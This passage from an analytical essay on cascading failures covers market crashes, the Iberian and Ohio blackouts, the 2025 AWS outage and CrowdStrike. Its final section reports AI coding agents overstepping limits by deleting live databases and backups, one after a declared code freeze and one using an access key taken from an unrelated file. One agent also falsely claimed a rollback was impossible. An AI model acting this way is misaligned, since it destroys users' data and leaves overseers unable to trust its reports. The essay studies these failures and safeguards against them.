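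The data company Nanex objected that the fund's program had waited for others to accept its offers and had sold most of its contracts after the market hit bottom. Nanex instead blamed a flood of quotes and delays in price feeds (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*). The regulators' figures partly support Nanex on timing, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. But in the thirteen minutes up to then, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The fund alone sold more than that, so its sales are hard to see as incidental.

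In 2015 the American authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Misleading orders and a badly designed selling program could both have contributed, and neither would have done as much damage on a calm day with plenty of buyers.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) used the exchange's audit trail to sort more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups. They concluded that high-frequency trading firms had not triggered the crash but had made the price swings worse. In a later version, Kirilenko and colleagues reported that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

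That finding indicates that the firms didn't panic, but it is not very reassuring. A program that never holds more than a few thousand contracts can help an ordinary market run smoothly, but it can't absorb 75,000. If the firms' programs were behaving as they did every day, testing any one of them on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

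The fault on 1 August 2012 was inside a single firm, Knight Capital, and its staff could see the effects almost at once. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. When it updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to tell when this function had completed an order, and had never retested the function.

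The new software reused an old setting that switched the function on. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without registering when customers' orders had been filled. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought roughly $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others. It first announced a loss of $440 million, which the SEC later put at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

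From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen lagged when volume was high and didn't show the limits each account was supposed to observe.

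The engineers then tried to fix the error by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This left the old function active on those servers too, so the error spread from one machine to eight. The attempted correction spread the fault because the staff had to act before they understood the cause.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that size. Such a connection was feasible, since another trading group at Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies when losses passed a limit. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the agency had brought under its rule on controls for firms with direct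 market access.

The exchanges' defences were of limited use here. A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading after a share's price moves by a set amount, so it may not trigger when a firm is ruining itself by trading far too much at fairly normal prices. Knight needed an automatic stop on its own orders, at the point where they left its systems.

### Crashes too brief for human reaction

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 price moves too fast for people to respond to in American shares from 2006 to 2011, or about a dozen per trading day. In each case, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. The final version of the paper appeared in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

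For comparison, Johnson and colleagues noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Price moves lasting longer than a second followed the usual statistical pattern in markets, in which large moves become rarer at a steady rate. As the researchers included shorter moves, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They interpreted this as the point at which people stop taking part and machines alone set prices.

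One explanation for large price swings is that very fast trading programs have to be simple, so many of them do the same thing. In a model of this, each trader reacts to the last m price moves, which allows 2^(m+1) strategies. With m = 3 there are only 16, so many of a thousand traders share a strategy and often buy or sell together. Typical price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, rather than with its square root as in an uncrowded market. AI trading systems built on shared models raise a similar concern.

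The count of these events has held up better than the explanation from Johnson's group, which blamed crowds of competing programs. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of the events from four especially volatile months and traced about 68% to intermarket sweep orders. These orders let a trader buy or sell through a whole list of offers at one exchange, even when better prices remain further down the lists at other exchanges, because American rules protected only the best price at each exchange. Golub's group therefore blamed the rules and the division of trading among many venues.

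*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found 5,529 such crashes among large American companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, one large order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%. A person could have placed such an order, so these crashes don't require programs reacting to one another. Even then, the crash lasts milliseconds and is over before anyone can react. The study's timestamps were accurate only to the second, which is a weakness for events this brief.

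These events do not necessarily threaten the wider market. In Braun and colleagues' data, about 91% of the seconds that contained an event contained only one. The worst second had eight, all of them crashes in energy companies. The usual event was therefore extremely fast but stayed in one share, as we would expect when the branching ratio is low.

Johnson's group suspected that the events were connected to the 2008 banking crisis, because the period they studied included the crisis and the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. They compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's body. But bad news about banks would also have scared off buyers and made bank share prices easier to move, so the crisis may have caused the events. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* argues that mini crashes contributed to a sudden swing in the government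 bond market, though it accepts that each one directly affects only one share.

More recent data favour the simpler explanation. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Nearly half of the increase came from one day in January 2021, when American Airlines shares had 444 events as a rush of buying squeezed investors who had bet against certain companies. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began, a sign that offers were already thinning out. By 2019 algorithms accounted for about 92% of American share trading, but Henrichs and colleagues think it may not matter whether people or programs are trading, because both can withdraw their offers.

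### The new price limits

In 2010 the United States already had market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the 1987 crash. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the flash crash stopped just short of it. Within weeks regulators and exchanges agreed on trading pauses for individual shares, and from 2013 they replaced these with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down.

Under this system, nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on every exchange. The band prevents shares in a company worth billions from trading for a penny, and the common pause stops orders from moving to another venue, as they did in 2010.

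Regulators also tightened the market-wide breakers. Before 3:25 p.m., a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all share trading for fifteen minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another fifteen. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The SEC made the limits for single shares permanent in 2019 and the market-wide breakers permanent in 2022.

The single-share limits worked badly in their first serious test, on 24 August 2015. After steep falls in China, American shares opened sharply lower that day, and many opened late. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, trading firms buy the fund and sell the basket until the prices match. They couldn't do this safely when some of the shares weren't trading or when trading in the fund itself might stop at any moment.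 Some large funds briefly fell by about a third, far more than the shares they held.

The limits then hindered the recovery. When a fund reopened at much too low a price, the system set a new band around that price. As buyers pushed the fund back towards its proper value, the price hit the top of the band and trading stopped again. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 funds and shares. The market-wide breakers did not trip because the S&P 500 never fell by 7%. The exchanges later changed the reopening procedure, partly so that a share's main exchange sets a price before trading resumes elsewhere.

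In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker tripped on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, trading stopped for fifteen minutes and resumed in an orderly way, and the fall never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the breakers had worked as intended, though its members were judging their own system.

But prices didn't bounce back as they had in 2010. On 16 March the S&P 500 closed about 12% down, well below the level at which trading had stopped that morning. After using the pause to think, many investors still wanted to sell because the news was bad. A pause works well when a price has fallen faster than willing buyers can respond, but it doesn't help if there are too few willing buyers. It would have the same limitation if many AI trading systems still recommended selling when the market reopened.

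The limits also don't affect most of the very brief crashes. In Braun and colleagues' data, the average move was about 1.5%, and fewer than 2% of events exceeded 5%. Limit Up-Limit Down operates only during regular trading hours, and Henrichs and colleagues found many of their events just after the 4:00 close. This seems a reasonable trade-off if the events stay small and isolated, since halting trading for every 1% move would keep the market closed most of the time.

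### What a market can stop and undo

This record suggests that automatic stops can contain a failure in the stock market, which counts against the condition that none does. Exchanges can stop trading without knowing what went wrong, and they have done so under severe pressure. The evidence that stops work is much weaker for faults inside a firm, such as Knight's, where controls were missing, and for stops that act on only one part of a connected system. The clearest warning is August 2015, when every halt followed its rules but together the halts kept prices wrong for longer.

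Other critical services are harder to stop safely than a stock exchange. Investors still own their shares when an exchange stops for fifteen minutes, but a power grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so automatic protection that disconnects a generator can worsen a power shortage.

Markets also have an unusual advantage in that exchanges can cancel trades after a failure, while a power cut can cause irreversible harm, such as a patient's death. A share trade starts as an entry in a record, and in 2010 the buyer normally had three business days to pay. The exchanges knew who was on each side and had rules for clearly erroneous trades, so they could cancel the penny sales before most of the money and shares had moved.

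Even trades are only partly reversible. The exchanges cancelled only those at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, so an investor who sold at half price was stuck with the loss. If a firm had bought a share cheaply and immediately sold it elsewhere, its purchase could be cancelled while its sale stood, leaving it owing a share it no longer had. Several firms told the regulators that they had worried about this when deciding whether to keep trading. Cancellation protected people who had sold for a penny, but the prospect of it also gave buyers a reason to stay away while prices were collapsing.

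## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity 27 seconds after the first large group of generators disconnected. Nobody can pause a power grid the way exchanges can pause trading for a few minutes. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people, some of whom lost power for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published the sequence of events in October 2025 and its findings on the causes in March 2026.

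AI did not cause the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains it in terms of rising voltage, generators that followed fixed rules, and equipment that people had to switch by hand. A Spanish government committee also ruled out a cyberattack, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025).

### Voltage, frequency and protective disconnection

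Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), but the exact voltage varies from place to place, and too high a voltage can damage equipment. Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, measured in hertz. In Europe it is 50 hertz. Large generators across most of the continent turn in step, so the frequency is normally almost the same everywhere. It falls when people use more power than the generators supply.

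Operators control voltage mainly by managing reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when voltage is high, can absorb the surplus. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so sending less electricity along a line tends to raise its voltage.

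Protective relays measure voltage, current or frequency and disconnect, or "trip", a generator or line when the measurement passes a set limit. Tripping can save a machine from damage but make conditions worse for the rest of the grid. Many of the Spanish solar and wind plants that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the plants still connected.

### From the oscillations to the collapse

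Spain's grid had little room for error. Its rules let the voltage on the main grid reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, while some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kV. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less. Conventional power stations were supposed to respond to the voltage, but several did not do so reliably.

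At 12:03 p.m., half an hour before the collapse, the voltage began swinging up and down about 0.6 times a second, and it continued for nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, traces this to a probable control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz. At 12:19 a slower swing began, of a kind engineers know well, in which distant parts of the European grid oscillate against each other.

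Operators in Spain and France connected more lines and reduced the flow of power between the two countries. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes how these steps calmed the swings but raised the voltage. Spanish operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the swings had temporarily pulled the voltage down. When the voltage started to climb after 12:22, they began reconnecting reactors and asked a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start up. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, but the grid collapsed about ten minutes later.

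At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV. Over the next minute large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and many smaller plants cut theirs or disconnected. The voltage rose quickly, and the larger trips began.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
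| 12:33:16 | Solar plants trip at two sites in Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants start tripping across five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Trips continue |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France and Morocco have disconnected | Trips continue |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses | Nearly everything |

The next large loss came 19 seconds after the Granada trip, and another followed about a second later. Even an operator who understood the Granada trip immediately would have had less than half a minute to act.

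The table does not give a reliable branching ratio. Although 727 MW is about twice 355 MW, the voltage was already rising for other reasons, so some of the Badajoz plants might have tripped anyway. The blackout was a cascade, but it also had a common cause. Many plants were prone to trip because their protection settings were too sensitive or otherwise did not match the rules. At Granada, the transformer tripped when the voltage on the main grid was only about 418 kV.

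Some details of the blackout cannot be recovered. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no fault records and that poorly synchronised clocks made the exact order of events hard to establish. Red Eléctrica could identify only 834 MW of losses in the third group of trips, although the fall in frequency suggested about 1,150 MW.

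The companies involved disagree about who was most at fault. Red Eléctrica blames power plants that tripped too early or failed to control voltage. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, puts more emphasis on how the grid was run. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and notes that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled than on any other day in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest power companies, paid for the review. The ENTSO-E panel found no single cause, and its simulations indicated that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

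### Why automatic load shedding failed

Load shedding automatically cuts off some customers so that the grid can keep supplying the others. Like a market circuit breaker, it responds to a single measurement, in this case frequency. When frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps that were moving water uphill to store energy. At 49.3 hertz they disconnected another 588 MW, and at 49 hertz they began cutting off industrial sites and other consumers.

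Cutting off customers would have been a sensible response to an ordinary shortage of power. In Spain, however, high voltage had caused the shortage, and the cascade was well under way by the time the frequency had fallen far enough to trigger the relays. Cutting off customers also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further and helped trip more generators. The panel concluded that the load-shedding schemes in both countries had worked as designed.

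More inertia would not have prevented the collapse. Inertia comes from heavy spinning machinery and slows changes in frequency, and some commentators had blamed Spain's reliance on solar power for a lack of it. In the panel's simulations, the Spanish and Portuguese grids lost synchronization with the rest of Europe even with extra inertia.

Faster control of the shunt reactors might well have helped. Just before the collapse, only about 58% of their capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest by hand. Spain lacked suitable automatic control, although the technology existed. According to EPRI, France has automated about half of its comparable equipment. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, automatic controls switched 35 such devices in quick succession and helped keep the grid running. The panel recommended that grid operators automate their reactors, which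 they can do with fixed rules and no AI.

The lines to France tripped automatically, which kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe, apart from a small area near the border that briefly lost power. Red Eléctrica argues that nobody could have isolated part of Spain in the same way, because the lines inside the peninsula are too densely interconnected.

### Hours of restoration

Those trips also left neighboring grids working. Power from France reached a substation in the Basque Country at 12:43 p.m., the first successful step in restoring supply (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Portugal started two power stations that can run without outside electricity, and reconnected to Spain that evening. Portugal had fully restored its grid by 12:22 a.m., and every substation on Spain's main grid had power by about 4:00 a.m. By 7:00 a.m. Red Eléctrica was meeting 99.95% of demand.

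Restoring the Spanish grid took roughly two thousand times as long as the collapse. Engineers tried and failed to restart several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, from local power stations, so they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Phone systems also failed at some power plants and local distribution companies. The blackout was severe, but people recovered from it within a day.

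### Ohio in 2003, where the alarms went quiet

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 built up much more slowly. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, the power company that ran the grid in northern Ohio. Operators depended on the alarms to learn when a line had failed, and they received no warning that the alarms had stopped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs what followed.

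At 2:41 the main computer running the alarms failed. The system moved the stalled software to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main computer at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. Pens on the paper charts kept drawing flat lines at the last values received.

From 3:05, important power lines began to trip after touching overgrown trees. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about the failures, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their outdated screens and discounted the calls. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but one of its analysts had switched off a monitoring program's automatic timer while fixing the program and had forgotten to switch it back on before going to lunch.

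By about 3:46 people at FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to see the danger. Only cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout. Nobody tried this, and it may have been too late for it to work. At 4:06 another major line tripped and the failure spread rapidly across the region, leaving about 50 million people without power.

For most of that afternoon, Ohio's operators had enough time to prevent the cascade but did not know they needed to. Spain's operators had more information but much less time. They had seen half an hour of trouble and, in recordings that EPRI reviewed, discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south. They had noticed the problem and asked for help, but it did not arrive in time.

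The 2003 blackout had causes beyond a software bug. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation that oversees grid reliability in North America, attributes it to what people and companies decided or failed to do, such as not keeping trees away from the lines.

### Power and communication networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), published in *Nature* in 2010, models what can happen when networks depend on each other in this way.

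The model has two networks, which we can think of as power stations and computers. Each power station is paired at random with one computer, and if either fails, so does the other. If an accident destroys some of the power stations, their computers therefore fail too. Any part of a network that is now cut off from its main connected group also stops working, which disables its partners in the other network. Those losses may cut off more of the first network, and the process repeats until nothing else fails.

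For randomly linked networks, the outcome depends on the average number of links per node, k, and on the share of nodes that survive the initial accident, p. Let P be the share still working at the end. In a single network,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group. In the paired networks, a node and its partner both need such a link, so the term is squared:

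P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

When nodes have an average of four links each, the large working group in a single network shrinks gradually as the accident destroys more nodes, and disappears when 75% are destroyed. The paired networks collapse when the accident has destroyed only about 39%. Around that point, slightly more damage reduces the share of nodes in each network that still work after the failures stop spreading from about 31% to almost zero.

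Buldyrev and colleagues also found that uneven networks, where a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few, are more fragile in pairs. Hubs usually make a single network more resistant to random damage, but in a pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

The sudden collapse is striking, but the percentages do not transfer to a real grid. In the model, every node relies on one randomly chosen partner and fails immediately without it. Real control centres have batteries and generators, and a power station can often keep running for a while without its data link. The model also omits voltage, frequency and current, so it cannot show how a Spanish solar plant with a working grid connection could still trip because the voltage was too high.

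Neither blackout followed the back-and-forth pattern that Buldyrev and colleagues describe. In Ohio the computers failed before the power did, and in Spain the cascade stayed within the power grid and took less than half a minute. The grid's dependence on communications mattered more afterwards, when failed phone systems slowed Spain's recovery. ENTSO-E's panel recommended that grid operators and important power plants have at least 24 hours of communications that do not rely on public networks.

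### How much of the grid AI controls

On a modern grid, relays and local controllers with fixed rules take the fastest actions, while people make most decisions about switching major lines. AI mainly supports those people. Grid operators have used machine learning for years to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and newer tools help staff sort through information. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI software to analyse reports about out-of-service equipment. There is little public evidence that any national grid operator lets AI switch high-voltage equipment without a person's approval, so the condition about approval is not clearly met in the control room.

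Advice from AI can still do damage if people rely on it. Suppose a control room used AI to pick out the important alarms from thousands of minor ones. If it wrongly filtered out a line failure, operators could, like FirstEnergy's, see no sign of trouble while the grid was failing. They would be worse off if they had also lost practice at checking the raw readings. A separate alarm that sounds when the AI tool stops working would detect a crash, but not a wrong answer from a tool that is still running.

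AI has a more direct role in electricity trading. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, uses machine learning in deciding when large batteries charge or discharge, and carries out those decisions automatically. Red Eléctrica complains that solar plants already change their output within seconds when market prices move, which can shift the voltage before other controls respond. If hundreds of batteries and solar plants followed the same faulty price forecast, they could all change their output at once. Grid operators could limit the damage by capping how fast each plant may change its output. ENTSO-E's panel recommended smoothing such changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

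AI also affects the grid through the large amounts of power its data centres use. On 10 July 2024, protective equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Many data centres had backup systems that counted the dips and switched the centres to their own power after several in quick succession. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once, and staff had to reconnect much of it by hand.

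The grid survived, although operators had to lower the voltage, which had risen when demand suddenly fell. AI made none of these decisions. The data centres reacted together because their backup systems followed similar rules, so this was mostly a common-cause failure. It matters for grids with more AI because a larger group of data centres with the same settings could remove much more demand in the same few seconds, and a rapid rise in voltage can be very dangerous, as it was in Spain.

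Studies in which AI runs a grid are much further from practice. The paper by Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov describes an invented national blackout, which is useful for tracing how one AI system's mistake might affect others but can't be used to estimate how often that would happen. The French grid operator RTE has gone further by running competitions in which AI agents operate a simulated grid. If an agent leaves a line overloaded, the line disconnects, and the resulting cascade can end in a simulated blackout. These tests are evidence that AI control can fail in this way, but the simulator advances in five-minute steps, and the whole Spanish collapse took less time than one step.

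The consulting firm Gartner predicted in a 2026 press release that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It published no method for checking the date, so the forecast is best read as its analysts' opinion. It could also be hard to tell whether the forecast had come true. ENTSO-E's panel spent just over ten months on the Iberian blackout and still couldn't explain some of the early trips, because the plants had kept no record of them. Investigators looking for an AI system's mistake would need the same plant records, as well as a log of the system's inputs and actions.

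## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 and AI agents with live access

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. Amazon had far better records of the outage than the experts who investigated Spain's blackout, who had to work around missing plant records, and it published the times of the main events. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a timing fault in the company's automation and does not mention AI. Outsiders can't check the internal logs, but Amazon had little reason to invent an account in which its own software deleted its own addresses and failed to restore them.

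### How the address record became empty

AWS rents out computers, storage and databases from groups of data centres called regions. The outage began in the northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. They need updating whenever AWS adds machines or a machine fails, so AWS automates the updates.

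One program, the Planner, monitors the machines and regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses to use. Another, the Enactor, writes the plan into the DNS. AWS runs three Enactors in separate data centres so that updates continue if one fails. An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. That night two Enactors collided:

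1. One Enactor ran into unusual delays and kept retrying, while the Planner produced many newer plans.
2. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly everywhere and began deleting old plans.
3. Just then the first Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address for the region. Its check had been correct at the start, but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, and every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared with it.

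Deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state. Having three Enactors didn't help, because the inconsistency blocked every later update from all of them. Engineers had to correct the record by hand. This fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well, since each program followed its own rules and the failure came from an order of events that nobody had planned for.

### From the database to servers and load balancers

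The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and attempts to connect to DynamoDB in the region began failing at once. Engineers started investigating immediately but took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source. The outage had also disabled internal tools they needed for the repair, and they got those working again at about 1:15 a.m. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again within 15 minutes.

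By then the fault had caused other problems that continued without it, and AWS needed almost twelve more hours to get most of its services back to normal.

| Part of AWS | Trouble begins | Main steps by engineers | Normal again |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | Find the source by 12:38 a.m. and restore the addresses by 2:25 a.m. | 2:40 a.m. |
| Launching new servers | 11:48 p.m. | Limit incoming work and restart management machines from 4:14 a.m. | 1:50 p.m. |
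| Network settings for new servers | 6:21 a.m. | Reduce the load on the system that sends them out | 10:36 a.m. |
| Load balancers | 5:30 a.m. | Notice at 6:52 a.m. and switch off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. |

Servers that customers were already renting kept running. To start new ones, AWS's management software needs a lease on each physical machine, a temporary claim that it has to keep renewing. The renewals relied on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all. It had so many requests to process that they timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

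In a hypothetical example, the software can process 1,000 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. A queue of 4,000 requests clears in four minutes. In a queue of 20,000, the last 15,000 expire before the software reaches them, then rejoin the queue as new requests. The software keeps running at full capacity but completes very little work, even though the original fault is gone.

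AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers worked cautiously to avoid making matters worse, and several attempts failed. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. they had restored every lease.

That released a backlog of network settings, so for hours new servers started without a working connection. The delay also disrupted the load balancers, which spread customers' requests across many servers. A load balancer regularly tests its servers and stops using any that fail. Because some servers' network settings hadn't arrived, healthy machines alternately failed and passed these tests. The extra work slowed the tests, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took whole groups of machines out of service. The errors stopped once engineers switched failover off.

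Failover is a kind of automatic stop because it isolates failed equipment. In this outage it isolated working equipment, much as trading firms' own automatic stops removed buyers in May 2010. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove through failover. It also turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the timing fault.

The first hours were mostly a common-cause failure, because many services lost the same database at once. The cascade began during the recovery, when the returning database set off the rush for leases, the leases released the network backlog, and the backlog disrupted the load balancers. This took hours, so engineers had far more time than Spain's grid operators. They still couldn't keep up, which suggests that unfamiliar failures can spread faster than people can correct them, even at a moderate speed.

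Some fallbacks worked. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. AWS's support centre also moved to another region as designed, but customers couldn't open support cases until 2:40 a.m. because a program that looked up their accounts was returning invalid responses, and the centre could bypass that program only when it failed to respond. Companies that ran call centres on AWS had problems well into the following day, and some of their callers heard busy tones or silence.

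### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a much purer common-cause failure. The security company sent Windows computers a new settings file for its software, and an ordinary programming error made the computers crash when they read it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within about 80 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

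The crashed computers didn't bring down others, so the branching ratio from the earlier arithmetic was close to zero, but the number of initial failures was enormous. Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that hadn't yet received it. Many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so a technician had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If only a quarter of the machines had each needed fifteen minutes of work, the total would have been more than half a million hours.

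Amazon's engineers could restore DynamoDB's addresses from one place, whereas CrowdStrike's recovery was slow even though the company corrected its faulty file quickly. CrowdStrike later began sending update files of this kind to a small group of machines first. The same precaution would make sense for any AI agent that can change thousands of machines at once.

### Deletions by AI agents

The agents in the best-documented incidents so far had a much smaller reach. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which an agent deleted a company's live data.

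The first became public in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted the application's live database anyway. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the agent's later messages included an apology for a "catastrophic failure" and a false statement that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed it, although The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Replit's rollback restored the data. If Lemkin had given up, the agent's wrong answer could easily have made the loss permanent, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account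 of the damage.

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using an AI agent to move a website to AWS. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how the agent ran a command that deleted the infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The command removes everything listed in a file, and the agent was using an out-of-date version of that file. The automatic backups were also deleted. AWS support staff found a copy that AWS held internally, and Grigorev had his data back a day later.

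The fastest case came in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a mismatch in login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database and its backups. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, the hosting company, recovered the data from its own backups. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explained that Railway's system had accepted the agent's request as it would a request from any other program with a valid key.

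Railway already held deletions that customers made through its website for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway now delays both. Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. The delay gives customers two days to notice a deletion, which is a much easier way to protect data than trying to make people react faster.

Kaya and colleagues point out that in all three cases the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach. To test how much such layers matter, they used scripts, without any AI, to reproduce 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, on four kinds of database. The minimum backup setup that the databases' makers recommend undid every loss of protected data.

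They then gave ordinary tasks to agents built on small, freely available models, using nine kinds of database. With default settings, one database never permanently lost protected data, because it automatically saves a copy before large deletions. On two others, 15% of trials ended in permanent loss. The best and worst models differed by about as much. In over half of all the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a spare copy of one table. Larger models may well behave differently. Missing reports are a greater concern for correction time. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting.

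None of the three deletions spread through a sector. The one at PocketOS also harmed its customers, but the harm seems to have stopped with them. The cases are good evidence that companies let agents act without approval of each step and that an agent can do serious damage before anyone notices, but they provide very little evidence about the branching ratio.

They are also the cases that ended well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, some of them deliberate exploits. In 40% of the reports with a known outcome, the owner could not fully recover the files. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined roughly 545 failures of coding agents and found that 31.1% involved lost data. Neither percentage measures how often agents fail, because people rarely report the jobs that go well.

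### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

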